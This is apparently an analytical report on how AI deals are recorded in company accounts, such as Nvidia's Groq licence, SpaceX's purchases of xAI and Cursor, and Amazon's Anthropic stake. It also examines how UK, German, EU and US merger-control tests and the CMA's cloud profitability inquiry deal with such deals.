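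Goodwill can change with the buyer's share price. If the buyer agrees to pay with 100 million shares worth $100 each, and they trade at $120 when the deal closes, the recorded price is $12 billion instead of $10 billion. Goodwill rises from $6 billion to $8 billion, although the developer's models and staff haven't changed.

Two years after the deal, the buyer has amortised the weights to zero. Perhaps it has also spent $3 billion training a much better successor and expensed the cost. Its balance sheet then shows nothing for either model, but still shows $6 billion of goodwill from buying the first model's developer.

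### A licence that Nvidia recorded as a business

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained. On 24 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hire its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Press reports put the price at $20 billion. Three months earlier, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion.

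According to Nvidia's annual report, the company did not buy any of Groq's shares, existing products or customer contracts. It paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, including interest, within a year. It recorded $2.5 billion of developed technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, so goodwill made up about 85 percent of the recorded assets.

Nvidia recorded new goodwill, which a company does only when it buys a business. Its accountants must therefore have concluded that the licence and job offers together amounted to one, although the report does not say so outright. The technology made up only about 15 percent of the recorded total, far short of "substantially all".

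If Nvidia had accounted for the deal as a purchase of assets rather than of a business, it would have had to assign the whole $16.9 billion cost to the licence and the workforce. Written off over five years, that comes to about $3.4 billion a year. Instead, Nvidia charges $500 million a year for the technology, which it gave a five-year life, and makes no regular charge for the goodwill. The difference could turn a smaller buyer's profit into a loss, but it hardly matters to Nvidia, which earned $53.5 billion of operating income in the three months to April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

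#### What the $14.4 billion paid for

Nvidia valued the technology by what it would cost to recreate rather than what it might earn. It describes the goodwill as "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". The note is more informative than most, but it doesn't show how much of the price was for engineers, chips they had not yet designed or anything else.

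Nvidia paid nearly two and a half times Groq's September valuation, even though it did not get the whole company. One explanation is that Nvidia could earn far more from Groq's designs than Groq could, because it already sells to almost every large buyer of AI chips. Another is that the valuation was out of date. A third is that Nvidia was willing to pay extra to weaken a competitor. All three would increase goodwill in the same way, but only the third would give a competition authority reason to object.

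The annual report also gives no figure for the pay of the people Nvidia hired. A company normally records pay for future work as an expense as employees earn it, not as part of the purchase price. That might account for some of the $3 billion gap between the recorded price and the reported $20 billion, although Nvidia does not explain the gap. As of 25 January 2026, Nvidia had promised staff across the whole company $14.8 billion of share awards that they had not yet earned. It does not say how much of this was for people from Groq.

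Nvidia would probably not have to write down the goodwill even if all the engineers from Groq left. It assigned the goodwill to its Compute & Networking unit, which also sells its main AI chips, and the impairment test compares the value of the whole unit with its recorded amount. Nvidia's total recorded assets were $259 billion in April 2026, while investors had valued the company at $5 trillion the previous October. The unit could therefore lose everything it gained from Groq and still pass the test easily.

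### The senators' complaint

American companies have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before completing certain deals, so that the authorities can investigate. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to ask whether the company had structured the Groq deal to avoid this process. They argued that Nvidia "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

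The senators call this kind of deal a "reverse acquihire," in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its most important people, while the start-up continues to exist in name. They note that only three months earlier, Nvidia had made a similar deal with Enfabrica, which makes equipment for connecting AI chips. CNBC reported that Nvidia spent more than $900 million on that deal.

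Part of their complaint is overstated. They repeat a report that Nvidia would get all of Groq's assets, but Nvidia says it bought no customer contracts or existing products. Groq can also license its designs to other companies.

They argue more convincingly that this right has lost much of its value. A chip design needs constant improvement, and many of the people who would have improved Groq's now work for Nvidia. The letter cites reports that OpenAI had considered using Groq's chips and that talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

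That sequence fits the senators' argument but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI may have preferred Nvidia's offer. The deal may also have brought Groq's technology to customers sooner. On 16 March, less than three months after the announcement, Nvidia unveiled an inference processor that uses the technology. But Nvidia already had about 90 percent of the market for high-end data-centre graphics processors, according to the senators' figures, and Groq was one of the companies trying to sell an alternative.

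#### Substance and purpose

A company cannot always avoid notification by choosing a different legal form. The senators cite a federal rule, 16 CFR 801.90, under which the authorities disregard any transaction or device meant to avoid the notification requirements and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

Nvidia's accounts support the senators' view of the deal's substance, because Nvidia recorded it as the purchase of a business. This is not conclusive, since accounting and merger law define their terms differently. The accounts are much weaker evidence of why Nvidia structured the deal as it did. Nvidia might have wanted the engineers and designs without taking on Groq's customers, for example. It might also have wanted the tax benefit. Nvidia says the goodwill is tax deductible, which at the federal rate of 21 percent would eventually save it about $3 billion. A company that buys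 shares often can't claim that deduction.

The senators therefore asked Nvidia why it had not bought Groq. They also asked what share of Groq's staff it was hiring, who would own the chip designs and whether other companies could still license them. They requested answers by 3 April 2026.

If the deal escaped notification, the reason was probably its legal form rather than a low accounting figure, since the $17 billion price was clearly large. Expensing would matter under a rule that measured a target's size by its recorded assets. The model developer in the table above has recorded assets of $1.6 billion, less than a sixth of what the buyer paid for it.

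Accounting disclosure also comes too late to replace premerger notification, which lets the authorities act before a deal is completed. Nvidia published the split between technology and goodwill only after it had paid the $13 billion and hired the staff.

### SpaceX buys from its own controlling shareholder

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, which develops the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). SpaceX paid with its own shares. Neither valuation came with a fairness opinion, an investment bank's view on whether a price is fair.

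Elon Musk held a majority of the votes in both SpaceX and xAI, so accounting rules treated the deal as a reorganisation under common control instead of a purchase. SpaceX added xAI's assets and debts to its own at the amounts already in xAI's books. According to its prospectus, SpaceX recorded no new goodwill or other intangible assets. It had to treat xAI's earlier purchase of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in the same way because Musk controlled X too.

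Without this rule, an owner could raise the recorded value of a company's assets by selling the company to another one he controlled, at a price no outside buyer had tested. If Musk had priced xAI at $400 billion instead of $250 billion, purchase accounting would have produced another $150 billion of goodwill, even though xAI's technology would have been the same.

The rule makes less sense for shareholders who owned part of only one company. xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined business at the agreed values, but would have received about 13 percent if xAI had been valued at $150 billion. The price therefore moved a great deal of wealth between investors but did not affect the recorded value of xAI's technology.

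If an unrelated buyer had paid $250 billion and identified $50 billion of net assets, it would have recorded $200 billion of goodwill, almost ten times as much as Nvidia has.

#### Where Grok appears in the accounts

The rule also required SpaceX to restate its accounts for earlier years as though the companies had always been together. Its figures for the end of 2025 therefore include xAI, which it did not buy until February 2026.

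| $ million, end of year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment, at cost | 6,892 | 22,694 |
| Existing technology, after amortisation | 317 | 11 |
| Goodwill in the AI segment | 10,624 | 11,296 |

The amount SpaceX recorded for technology fell by 97 percent in a year when its spending on servers more than tripled their recorded cost. The technology it was amortising had a useful life of about three years, so most of it had probably come from Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. SpaceX expensed all its software development from 2023 to 2025. Grok therefore seems to be on the balance sheet at little or nothing.

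The $11.3 billion of goodwill in SpaceX's AI segment almost certainly comes from Musk's purchase of Twitter, a social network, rather than from the purchase of an AI company. SpaceX already had $11.4 billion of goodwill across all its businesses at the end of 2023, when xAI was nine months old, and the total has since changed mainly because of exchange rates.

SpaceX also records $835 million for X's user base and $408 million for its brand, which it can do because Musk bought them. The company wrote $3.8 billion off the brand when Musk renamed Twitter in 2023. But SpaceX lists no asset for X's archive of posts, although it sells customers the right to search and analyse the posts.

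#### Losing a team that was never on the books

Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, and Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". In a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing had not disclosed the departures. The group also suggested that SpaceX might need to test its assets for impairment.

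The complaint about disclosure is strong. Investors were about to buy shares in SpaceX, which had just valued xAI at $250 billion, and the loss of most of xAI's founders was plainly relevant. The argument about impairment is weaker, because a company can only write down what it has recorded. SpaceX recorded nothing new for xAI's team, and the AI segment's goodwill seems to date from before xAI had much of a team.

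When SpaceX bought xAI, common-control accounting left the price of xAI's team out of the accounts, so they could not show a loss when much of the team left. If this had been an ordinary purchase at $250 billion, the departures could have led to one of the largest write-downs ever.

### The contrast with Cursor

In August 2026 SpaceX completed another all-share purchase, of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The deal valued Anysphere at $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Musk did not control Anysphere, so purchase accounting should apply, which requires SpaceX to divide the price among Anysphere's software, customers, other assets and goodwill.

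SpaceX will therefore record tens of billions of dollars for Cursor, which it valued at less than a quarter of xAI. Part of that may be for Composer 2.5, a model Cursor built on weights that Moonshot gave away. SpaceX would then record Composer as an asset, while Grok, which xAI trained itself, stays at or near zero.

The two methods also affect reported revenue. SpaceX's rewritten accounts include all of xAI's revenue since the company began, but they should include Cursor's only from 14 August 2026. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That figure includes about half a quarter of Cursor's revenue, as well as income from computing leases, so the increase does not measure how many more people were using Grok.

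### Comparing firms by recorded intangibles

| Technology | How the company obtained it | What its accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's main AI chips | Designed them itself | Mostly research expense |
| Groq's chip designs | Nvidia licensed them and hired the engineers | $2.5 billion of technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill |
| Grok | SpaceX bought xAI under common control | No new asset |
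| Cursor | SpaceX bought Anysphere from outside owners | Most of a $60 billion price |

Groq's technology made up about three quarters of Nvidia's recorded intangible assets, excluding goodwill, in January 2026. Yet Nvidia became the dominant seller of AI chips with designs and software it mostly developed itself. In the three months to April, it spent $6.3 billion on research, about twice the recorded value of all its intangible assets at the quarter's end.

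Ranking companies by intangible assets and goodwill would be just as misleading. Nvidia had $24.0 billion in these categories in April 2026, and SpaceX had $13.4 billion at the end of 2025. If nearly all of Anysphere's price is recorded there, SpaceX's total will rise to about $73 billion, three times Nvidia's. A developer that trained all its own models could rank below both, even if it had the world's best model.

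Leaving out everything companies bought would make the comparison more consistent but leave almost nothing to compare. Adding up past research spending would be better, because it would put Nvidia's own chips and Groq's on the same basis, provided that Groq's earlier spending was public. Purchase accounting does not provide that figure, because a buyer has to publish the value it assigns to a target's technology but not what the target spent to develop it.

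Goodwill is more useful as a sign that a company has made a large deal. Nvidia's goodwill rose from $5.2 billion to $20.8 billion in a year, and Groq accounted for most of the increase. An official who read the goodwill note would have found that deal, which a search for share purchases alone would have missed. To judge the deal's effect on competition, the official would still need answers to the senators' questions about who had moved to Nvidia and whether other chipmakers could still license Groq's designs.

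## Amazon's stake in Anthropic and the limits of turnover tests

Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic but has recorded none of Anthropic's technology on its balance sheet, whereas Nvidia recorded Groq's technology without buying the company.

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It put $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's compute, under a contract worth at least $110 billion, and sells Claude to its cloud customers through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock also offers models from OpenAI, Moonshot and SpaceX, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). Amazon develops its own models too.

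Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter describes a facility of up to $20 billion for Anthropic. None of it was available at first, but the amount Anthropic can draw grows as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic draws the cash by issuing notes or shares to Amazon. It could then spend that cash on Amazon's cloud, so $1 billion might leave Amazon as an investment and return as revenue. The same report shows that Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI's shares, subject to conditions.

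Google has similar roles. Before the listing, Anthropic expected Amazon to end up with 14.7 percent of its shares and Google with 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, 14.7 percent would be worth about $257 billion. Microsoft, the third large cloud partner, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion.

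Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and that a separate trust can elect most of the board. Any power Amazon has over Anthropic must therefore come mainly from the contracts between them. KSL reports that Anthropic told investors its cloud partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

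### How Amazon records its stake

Amazon names Anthropic in its accounts and values the holding in some detail.

| $ billion | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Non-voting preferred shares | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Total | 60.6 | 74.2 |

Amazon had paid $8 billion for its stake in Anthropic. The remaining $66 billion came from increases in value, which reach its profit in two ways. While Amazon holds notes, any rise in their value goes straight into its equity. When the notes convert into shares, Amazon moves the related gain into profit. It then revalues the shares when it can observe a new price, such as when other investors buy similar ones, and includes the change in profit. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded $4.5 billion from conversions and $12.3 billion from new prices, mostly Anthropic's, which together made up about 42 percent of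 its profit before tax.

The effect then grew. Amazon's second-quarter results (2026) include $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from Anthropic, which was almost twice Amazon's operating income. In the third quarter, operating income rose 61 percent from a year earlier but net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter a year earlier had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

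These gains partly mirror the losses that Anthropic reported on its convertible notes.

Amazon says it does not meet the test for consolidating Anthropic, the same test Meta applied to Hyperion. That seems reasonable, since Amazon has no ordinary votes. Amazon therefore leaves Anthropic's models, data and compute contracts out of its accounts, and continues to count Anthropic's cloud payments as sales to an outside customer.

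If Amazon did take control, the sales between the two companies would cancel out, and Claude's weights would appear among Amazon's assets.

Amazon states that its exposure to loss on investments like its stake in Anthropic is generally limited to their recorded value and any future funding commitments. That amount does not include the business Amazon would lose if Anthropic, one of its largest cloud customers, failed.

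#### Microsoft's different method

Microsoft has used the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. Investors use this method when they have significant influence over a company but do not control it. Accountants usually presume significant influence once an investor holds 20 percent of the votes. The investor records its share of the company's profits and losses instead of revaluing its stake when the share price changes.

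Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for a quarter of a developer. The developer loses $8 billion during the year, but a later share sale values the whole company at $100 billion. Ignoring any dilution of the investor's stake, the two methods give these results:

| $ billion | Equity method | Method Amazon uses for its shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 10 | 10 |
| Effect on the investor's profit | −2 | +15 |
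| Recorded value at year end | 8 | 25 |

OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, and OpenAI's reorganisation increased it by $7.6 billion in the next quarter. Even the equity method can therefore produce a large gain when the developer makes no profit. This can happen when new investors buy in at a high price and the existing investor's smaller share is worth more than its recorded amount.

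The recorded values of Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI aren't directly comparable, because the two companies use different accounting methods. The choice of method is more informative, since Microsoft's use of the equity method implies that it had significant influence over OpenAI. But Amazon's use of a different method doesn't prove that it lacks influence over Anthropic, because the accounting test depends mainly on voting shares and board seats, and a cloud supplier may have influence without either.

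Google's owner, Alphabet, has sometimes disclosed less. In early 2025 it reported an $8 billion gain on its stake in a private company it did not name. Journalists identified the company as Anthropic.

### The UK decision on Amazon and Anthropic

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership in 2024, when Amazon had invested $4 billion. Its mergers intelligence staff had picked out the deal for investigation despite its unusual form. The CMA closed the inquiry that September, in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), because the deal did not meet the tests for a merger it may review.

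British law sets three conditions for the CMA to review a merger. The companies must have ceased to be distinct, which can happen when one gains material influence over the other's commercial policy. The deal must also pass one of two size tests. If the deal is already complete, the CMA must make any referral for an in-depth investigation within four months of completion or of the important facts becoming public, whichever is later.

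One size test was a turnover test, which lets an authority review a merger only if a party's sales exceed a set amount. In 2024, the target needed more than £70 million of UK sales in its last financial year. The CMA found that Anthropic's UK sales were below this threshold, but redacted the figure. Anthropic's prospectus has since shown that its worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million, or about £33 million, so its UK sales could not have met the threshold.

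The other test asked whether the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of a type of good or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA can choose the type of good or service and how to measure the share. It tried several descriptions and measures, but none met the test. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large models on which other AI products depend, and that the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors there.

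Because the partnership met neither size test, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, let alone whether the partnership harmed competition. But it said that compute and distribution agreements can create such influence if they make a developer dependent on its supplier. It thought Amazon's rights to consult and advise Anthropic on important business issues could also contribute. Amazon denied having material influence.

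#### Would different accounts have changed the result?

Recording Claude as an asset would have made no difference, because the turnover test measures sales. The figures did not mislead the CMA, which had the partnership's terms and had asked how much of Anthropic's compute came from Amazon, but it had no legal power to act on what it knew.

Sales are a poor sign of a young model developer's importance because the developer pays for training long before customers pay for the model. In 2023 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was more than ten times its revenue. A test based on spending would have identified Anthropic much sooner than one based on turnover, though it would also identify companies that spend heavily and achieve nothing. Amazon's investment also suggested Anthropic's importance, since few investors put $4 billion into a company with $41 million of sales unless they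 expect it to become much larger.

Anthropic now takes in more than £70 million a day worldwide, but the four-month limit means the CMA cannot use today's sales to reopen the deal it examined in 2024. The CMA might be able to examine Amazon's later investments if they gave Amazon a new level of influence.

A better size test might still not have led to intervention, because an authority can examine influence and still find that it has no case. In July 2024, the CMA opened a separate case, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), and concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

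### Two German cases and the number of local users

Since 2017, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has also been able to review deals whose targets have low sales, if the deal is worth more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Lawmakers reasoned that a digital company's value may show in its users and the price a buyer will pay before it shows in its revenue, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Acqui-hire* (2024).

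LexBlog reports that in 2023 the Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI, a standard that is easier to meet than the control European Union merger law requires. But Microsoft gained that influence through investments it made before 2023, when OpenAI did not yet have substantial activities in Germany. The authority therefore had no power to review the partnership, even though it had produced ChatGPT by then.

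The Bundeskartellamt reached the same result over Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees and obtained rights to its intellectual property. Microsoft had told the CMA that the staff had simply resigned and signed new contracts, and that the assets it obtained were only factors of production. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) rejected this kind of argument and called the deal a de facto takeover. The price exceeded the €400 million threshold, but Pi had too few German users for the deal to fall under German merger control.

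The authority counts monthly active users as an alternative to turnover, according to LexBlog. That works well for a company giving away a popular app, but less well for a developer that has strong researchers and has not yet launched anything locally. Anthropic opened its Claude app to most of Europe only in May 2024, two months after Amazon paid the last of its first $4 billion. The deal would therefore probably have failed the German test too.

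Noerr describes how the Inflection deal also escaped review by the European Commission. The Commission considered it a merger, but sales were too low for it to act alone. Seven EU countries asked it to take the case under a referral procedure, then withdrew their requests after the EU's top court restricted that procedure in a case about the medical companies Illumina and Grail. The CMA could review the deal and cleared it because few people used Inflection's products. That is some evidence that the German test did not let a harmful deal through, although low usage is a poor guide to what the departing researchers might have built.

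### Other ways to choose which deals to review

The main argument for turnover tests is that they are easy to apply and predictable. Both companies can use last year's sales to work out within an afternoon whether they must notify. Every alternative covers more young developers but adds work or uncertainty.

| Test | What brings a deal in | Amazon's first $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| UK turnover test in 2024 | Target's UK sales above £70 million | Failed |
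| German transaction value | Price above €400 million and substantial German operations | Would pass on price but probably fail on operations |
| New UK test | A large buyer with a 33 percent share, and a target with a UK link | Could pass |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A designated company gaining control of a digital business | Would probably fail, because the shares had no votes |
| Power to call in small deals | The authority's judgement that a deal may cause harm | Could pass if the law covers minority influence |

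#### Price and market value

A transaction-value test uses the buyer's estimate of the target's prospects, but it can still miss cheap early investments, such as the roughly $300 million that Google reportedly paid for about a tenth of Anthropic around the start of 2023. It can also be hard to apply. If a cloud company offers $200 million in cash, discounted chips and a promise of future funding, the parties and the authority may disagree about whether the total exceeds the €400 million threshold.

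The burden in Germany has been modest, with Noerr counting around 130 cases under the test, fewer than 20 a year. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and considering a target's potential future operations in Germany. The second change would address the Inflection problem directly, but companies would have to predict their own German business before they knew whether they had to notify a deal.

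Most of the extra deals would be harmless. Suppose a lower threshold brings in 500 more deals a year, each costing the companies €100,000 in legal fees and delay. If the authority catches two deals that would have harmed competition, the total cost is €50 million, or €25 million per harmful deal. That might be worth paying to protect competition in a large market, but a small start-up may not be able to wait several months for investment while an authority confirms that the deal is harmless.

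The EU's Digital Markets Act uses market value to identify large online platforms. A company meets the financial test if its EU turnover is at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or if its average market value over the last year is at least €75 billion. It must also run a type of service listed in the Act, such as a search engine, and normally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies designated by the Commission must report planned takeovers of digital businesses, even when the target's sales are tiny.

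Anthropic's value easily exceeds €75 billion, but the Act would apply to it only if it also ran one of the services the Act lists and had enough users. Market value has the advantage of reflecting expected profits, but it can rise or fall by a third in a few months with no change in the company's products. For a private company, it may rest on a single funding round. The reporting duty applies only when a designated company gains control of another, so Amazon could meet every size condition and still not have to report a non-voting minority stake.

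#### The new UK test and powers to call in deals

Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal when one party has at least a 33 percent share of supply and more than £350 million of sales in the UK, and the other has some link to the country. The target needs no minimum sales, and the companies' businesses need not overlap. Amazon might have met this test through its large share of British cloud services, and selling Claude to British customers would have given Anthropic its link. The CMA would then have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

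This flexibility invites more argument about which goods or services to count when calculating the 33 percent. It could also let the CMA review a company's unrelated purchases because the company has a high share in one narrow line of business. Notification in the UK is mostly voluntary, so buyers wouldn't have to file for every deal, but they would have to judge the risk that the CMA will step in. The same reform raised the ordinary turnover test to £100 million, which young developers are even less likely to meet.

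Italy and Sweden let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. In 2024 Italy used this power on Nvidia's purchase of the software start-up Run:ai and passed the case to the European Commission, which cleared it that December. Mundt dislikes such powers because companies can't tell in advance whether an authority will call in their deal. This is a serious drawback for start-ups that no authority ever investigates, because a cautious buyer may still offer them less or insist on waiting.

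Germany can also regulate a powerful company without finding that a merger took place. In a separate ruling on Microsoft's position across several markets, the Bundeskartellamt (2024) noted that Microsoft's strength in cloud services helps it form partnerships with AI developers and sell their models. Such a ruling allows the authority to prohibit particular conduct later, but it doesn't undo a partnership.

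### What the contracts showed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided the threshold problem by using its power to demand information for a study. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide details of their partnerships. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to equity and a share of revenue. The cloud companies had also obtained varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The companies also shared computing resources, intellectual property and confidential technical and financial information.

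The staff thought these terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could leave other start-ups with less access to chips and engineers. They did not find that the partnerships had broken the law, and much of the published report describes the contracts in general terms. But outsiders learned from it about several kinds of influence that no balance sheet would show, such as a right to see a developer's plans, which might be worth a great deal to a competitor.

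Such studies are slow and expensive. By the time this one appeared, Amazon had doubled its commitment to Anthropic to $8 billion. The FTC's demands also covered the contracts only as they stood at the time. Amazon and Anthropic have since added at least $10 billion of shares, a new financing facility and a much larger cloud contract.

### The missing figures for each cloud

Anthropic's listing could have provided information more regularly. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained that the company had left out some of the most important figures. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not disclose how much it earned through each company or paid to it. It also had not filed its contracts to buy compute from them, although American rules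 require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

The preliminary prospectus in mid-November still combined revenue from the three clouds into one figure, according to EconoTimes. They brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47 percent in 2025 and 44 percent, or about $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If that amount were split evenly, Amazon's share of Anthropic's revenue would be about 15 percent. If Amazon brought in three quarters of it, its share would be 33 percent, and Anthropic would have far more to lose from a dispute with Amazon.

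The published minimum commitments also don't show what Anthropic paid each cloud provider last quarter. Anthropic filed its financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but Rijo found that it had blacked out the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money and the revenue targets that can affect Google's. The secrecy is understandable, because each provider could use the figures to see how good a deal its competitors were getting.

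OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, show why the missing payments matter. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. Microsoft provided only about 2 percent of OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue. Its importance to OpenAI would therefore have been easy to miss in a review of customers but obvious in a review of suppliers.

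In 2024, the CMA obtained a similar figure for Anthropic, the share of its 2023 compute that came from Amazon, but the published decision leaves the number blank.

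## Measuring excess profit: the UK inquiry into cloud services

A turnover test stopped the CMA from examining Amazon's influence over Anthropic, but British law also lets it examine large technology companies through a market investigation. In this type of investigation, the CMA assesses whether competition is working across a whole market, and no merger is needed. The telecoms regulator Ofcom referred cloud services to the CMA for a market investigation in October 2023, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023).

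In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each supplied 30 to 40 percent of basic cloud infrastructure such as processing and storage. Google came third with 5 to 10 percent. The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital.

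That last finding relies on company accounts, and in particular on what they count as capital.

### Comparing returns with the cost of capital

Return on capital employed is a business's operating profit divided by its capital employed, which is the assets it uses minus liabilities such as unpaid supplier bills. The cost of capital is the return investors would expect from something equally risky. If companies' returns stay above their cost of capital, competitors should want to enter the market and undercut them until the extra profit disappears. The CMA treats a lasting gap between the two measures as a sign that something is stopping competitors from doing this.

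The CMA's *Appendix E*, which sets out the profitability analysis, estimates the cost of capital from share-price data. Amazon and Microsoft have little long-term debt, so the CMA used only the return that shareholders expect:

expected return = risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)

Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. The lowest estimates were a risk-free rate of 0.2 percent, a market return of 6.2 percent and a beta of 1, which give 6.2 percent before inflation. Adding 2 percent inflation and allowing for 15 percent tax raises this to 9.8 percent. The highest estimates gave 13.9 percent, so the CMA used a range of 10 to 14 percent.

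| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, $ billion | 14 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 40 |
| Return on assets minus estimated current liabilities | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Return on total assets | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

For its preferred measure, the CMA deducted supplier bills and customers' prepayments from AWS's assets. It kept the yearly results confidential but said they exceeded 20 percent in every year from 2018 to 2024. The estimate in the last row of the table is deliberately low because it deducts no liabilities, but it is still well above 14 percent.

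Microsoft was harder to measure because it does not keep a separate balance sheet for its cloud business. The CMA took Microsoft's figure for its public cloud equipment and estimated most of the rest from shares of revenue. It found that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had earned more than its cost of capital since the 2021 financial year, with returns of more than 20 percent in each of the last three years. The wider Cloud & Enterprise division, which also sells Windows Server and database software, earned more than 45 percent in every year from 2018 to 2024.

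### How missing intangibles change the result

Suppose a company has recorded capital of 100 and makes a profit of 30 after expensing 40 of research, a return of 30 percent. The last two columns of the table show what its return would be if it had capitalised its research over the years and still had 120 or 300 of that research on its balance sheet.

| | As reported | Intangibles of 120 | Intangibles of 300 |
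|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before research | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Charge for research | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Profit | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| Capital | 100 | 220 | 400 |
| Return | 30% | 18% | 8% |

With a 10 percent cost of capital and the same prices for customers, the company earns excess profit if its research is worth 120 but earns less than a normal return if it is worth 300.

The CMA's guidelines allow it to add intangibles that a company has not recorded if they pass three tests. The company must have incurred a cost mainly to earn money in the future. That cost must be on top of what the company needed to spend at the time to run the business. The spending must also have created an asset that the CMA can identify separately from the general running of the business.

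AWS argued that the CMA had left out its goodwill, brand, intellectual property and unfinished research. The CMA replied that AWS had not shown how these met the tests. AWS had estimated its goodwill as a share of Amazon's, in proportion to revenue, even though Amazon reports AWS's goodwill separately, at $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion. The CMA also found no evidence of what AWS had spent to build or buy its brand.

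The CMA had good reason to exclude goodwill on principle. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a buyer would pay 300 for a monopolist that has capital of 100 and is expected to earn 30 a year indefinitely. If the CMA counted the whole price as capital, the return would drop from 30 to 10 percent, and the monopoly profit would vanish from the figures once the company was sold.

The inquiry did include the customer relationships and technology that Microsoft had recorded when it bought GitHub, which hosts software code, and Nuance, which makes speech and healthcare software. It also tested adding intangibles from other cloud acquisitions, which changed AWS's return by less than 0.1 percentage points, Azure's by less than 0.3 and Cloud & Enterprise's by less than 1.5.

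Those tests offer limited reassurance because they cover only intangibles that the companies bought, and the largest omission is probably what they built themselves. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft capitalises research and development once a product is technologically feasible, so any resulting assets would already be on its balance sheet. But Microsoft says in its annual reports that its software generally reaches this point shortly before release, by which time Microsoft has expensed most of the cost. The CMA also built Cloud & Enterprise's capital mainly from equipment and current assets, so it might have missed even the software that Microsoft did capitalise.

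For AWS, the CMA thought it highly unlikely that research costs were additional to the necessary costs of running the business. The CMA has a point, since a cloud company that stopped improving its services would soon lose customers. But a company also has to keep replacing its servers, and those still count as capital. Capitalising steady research spending would lower the return on capital, because it would add to capital and leave profit unchanged.

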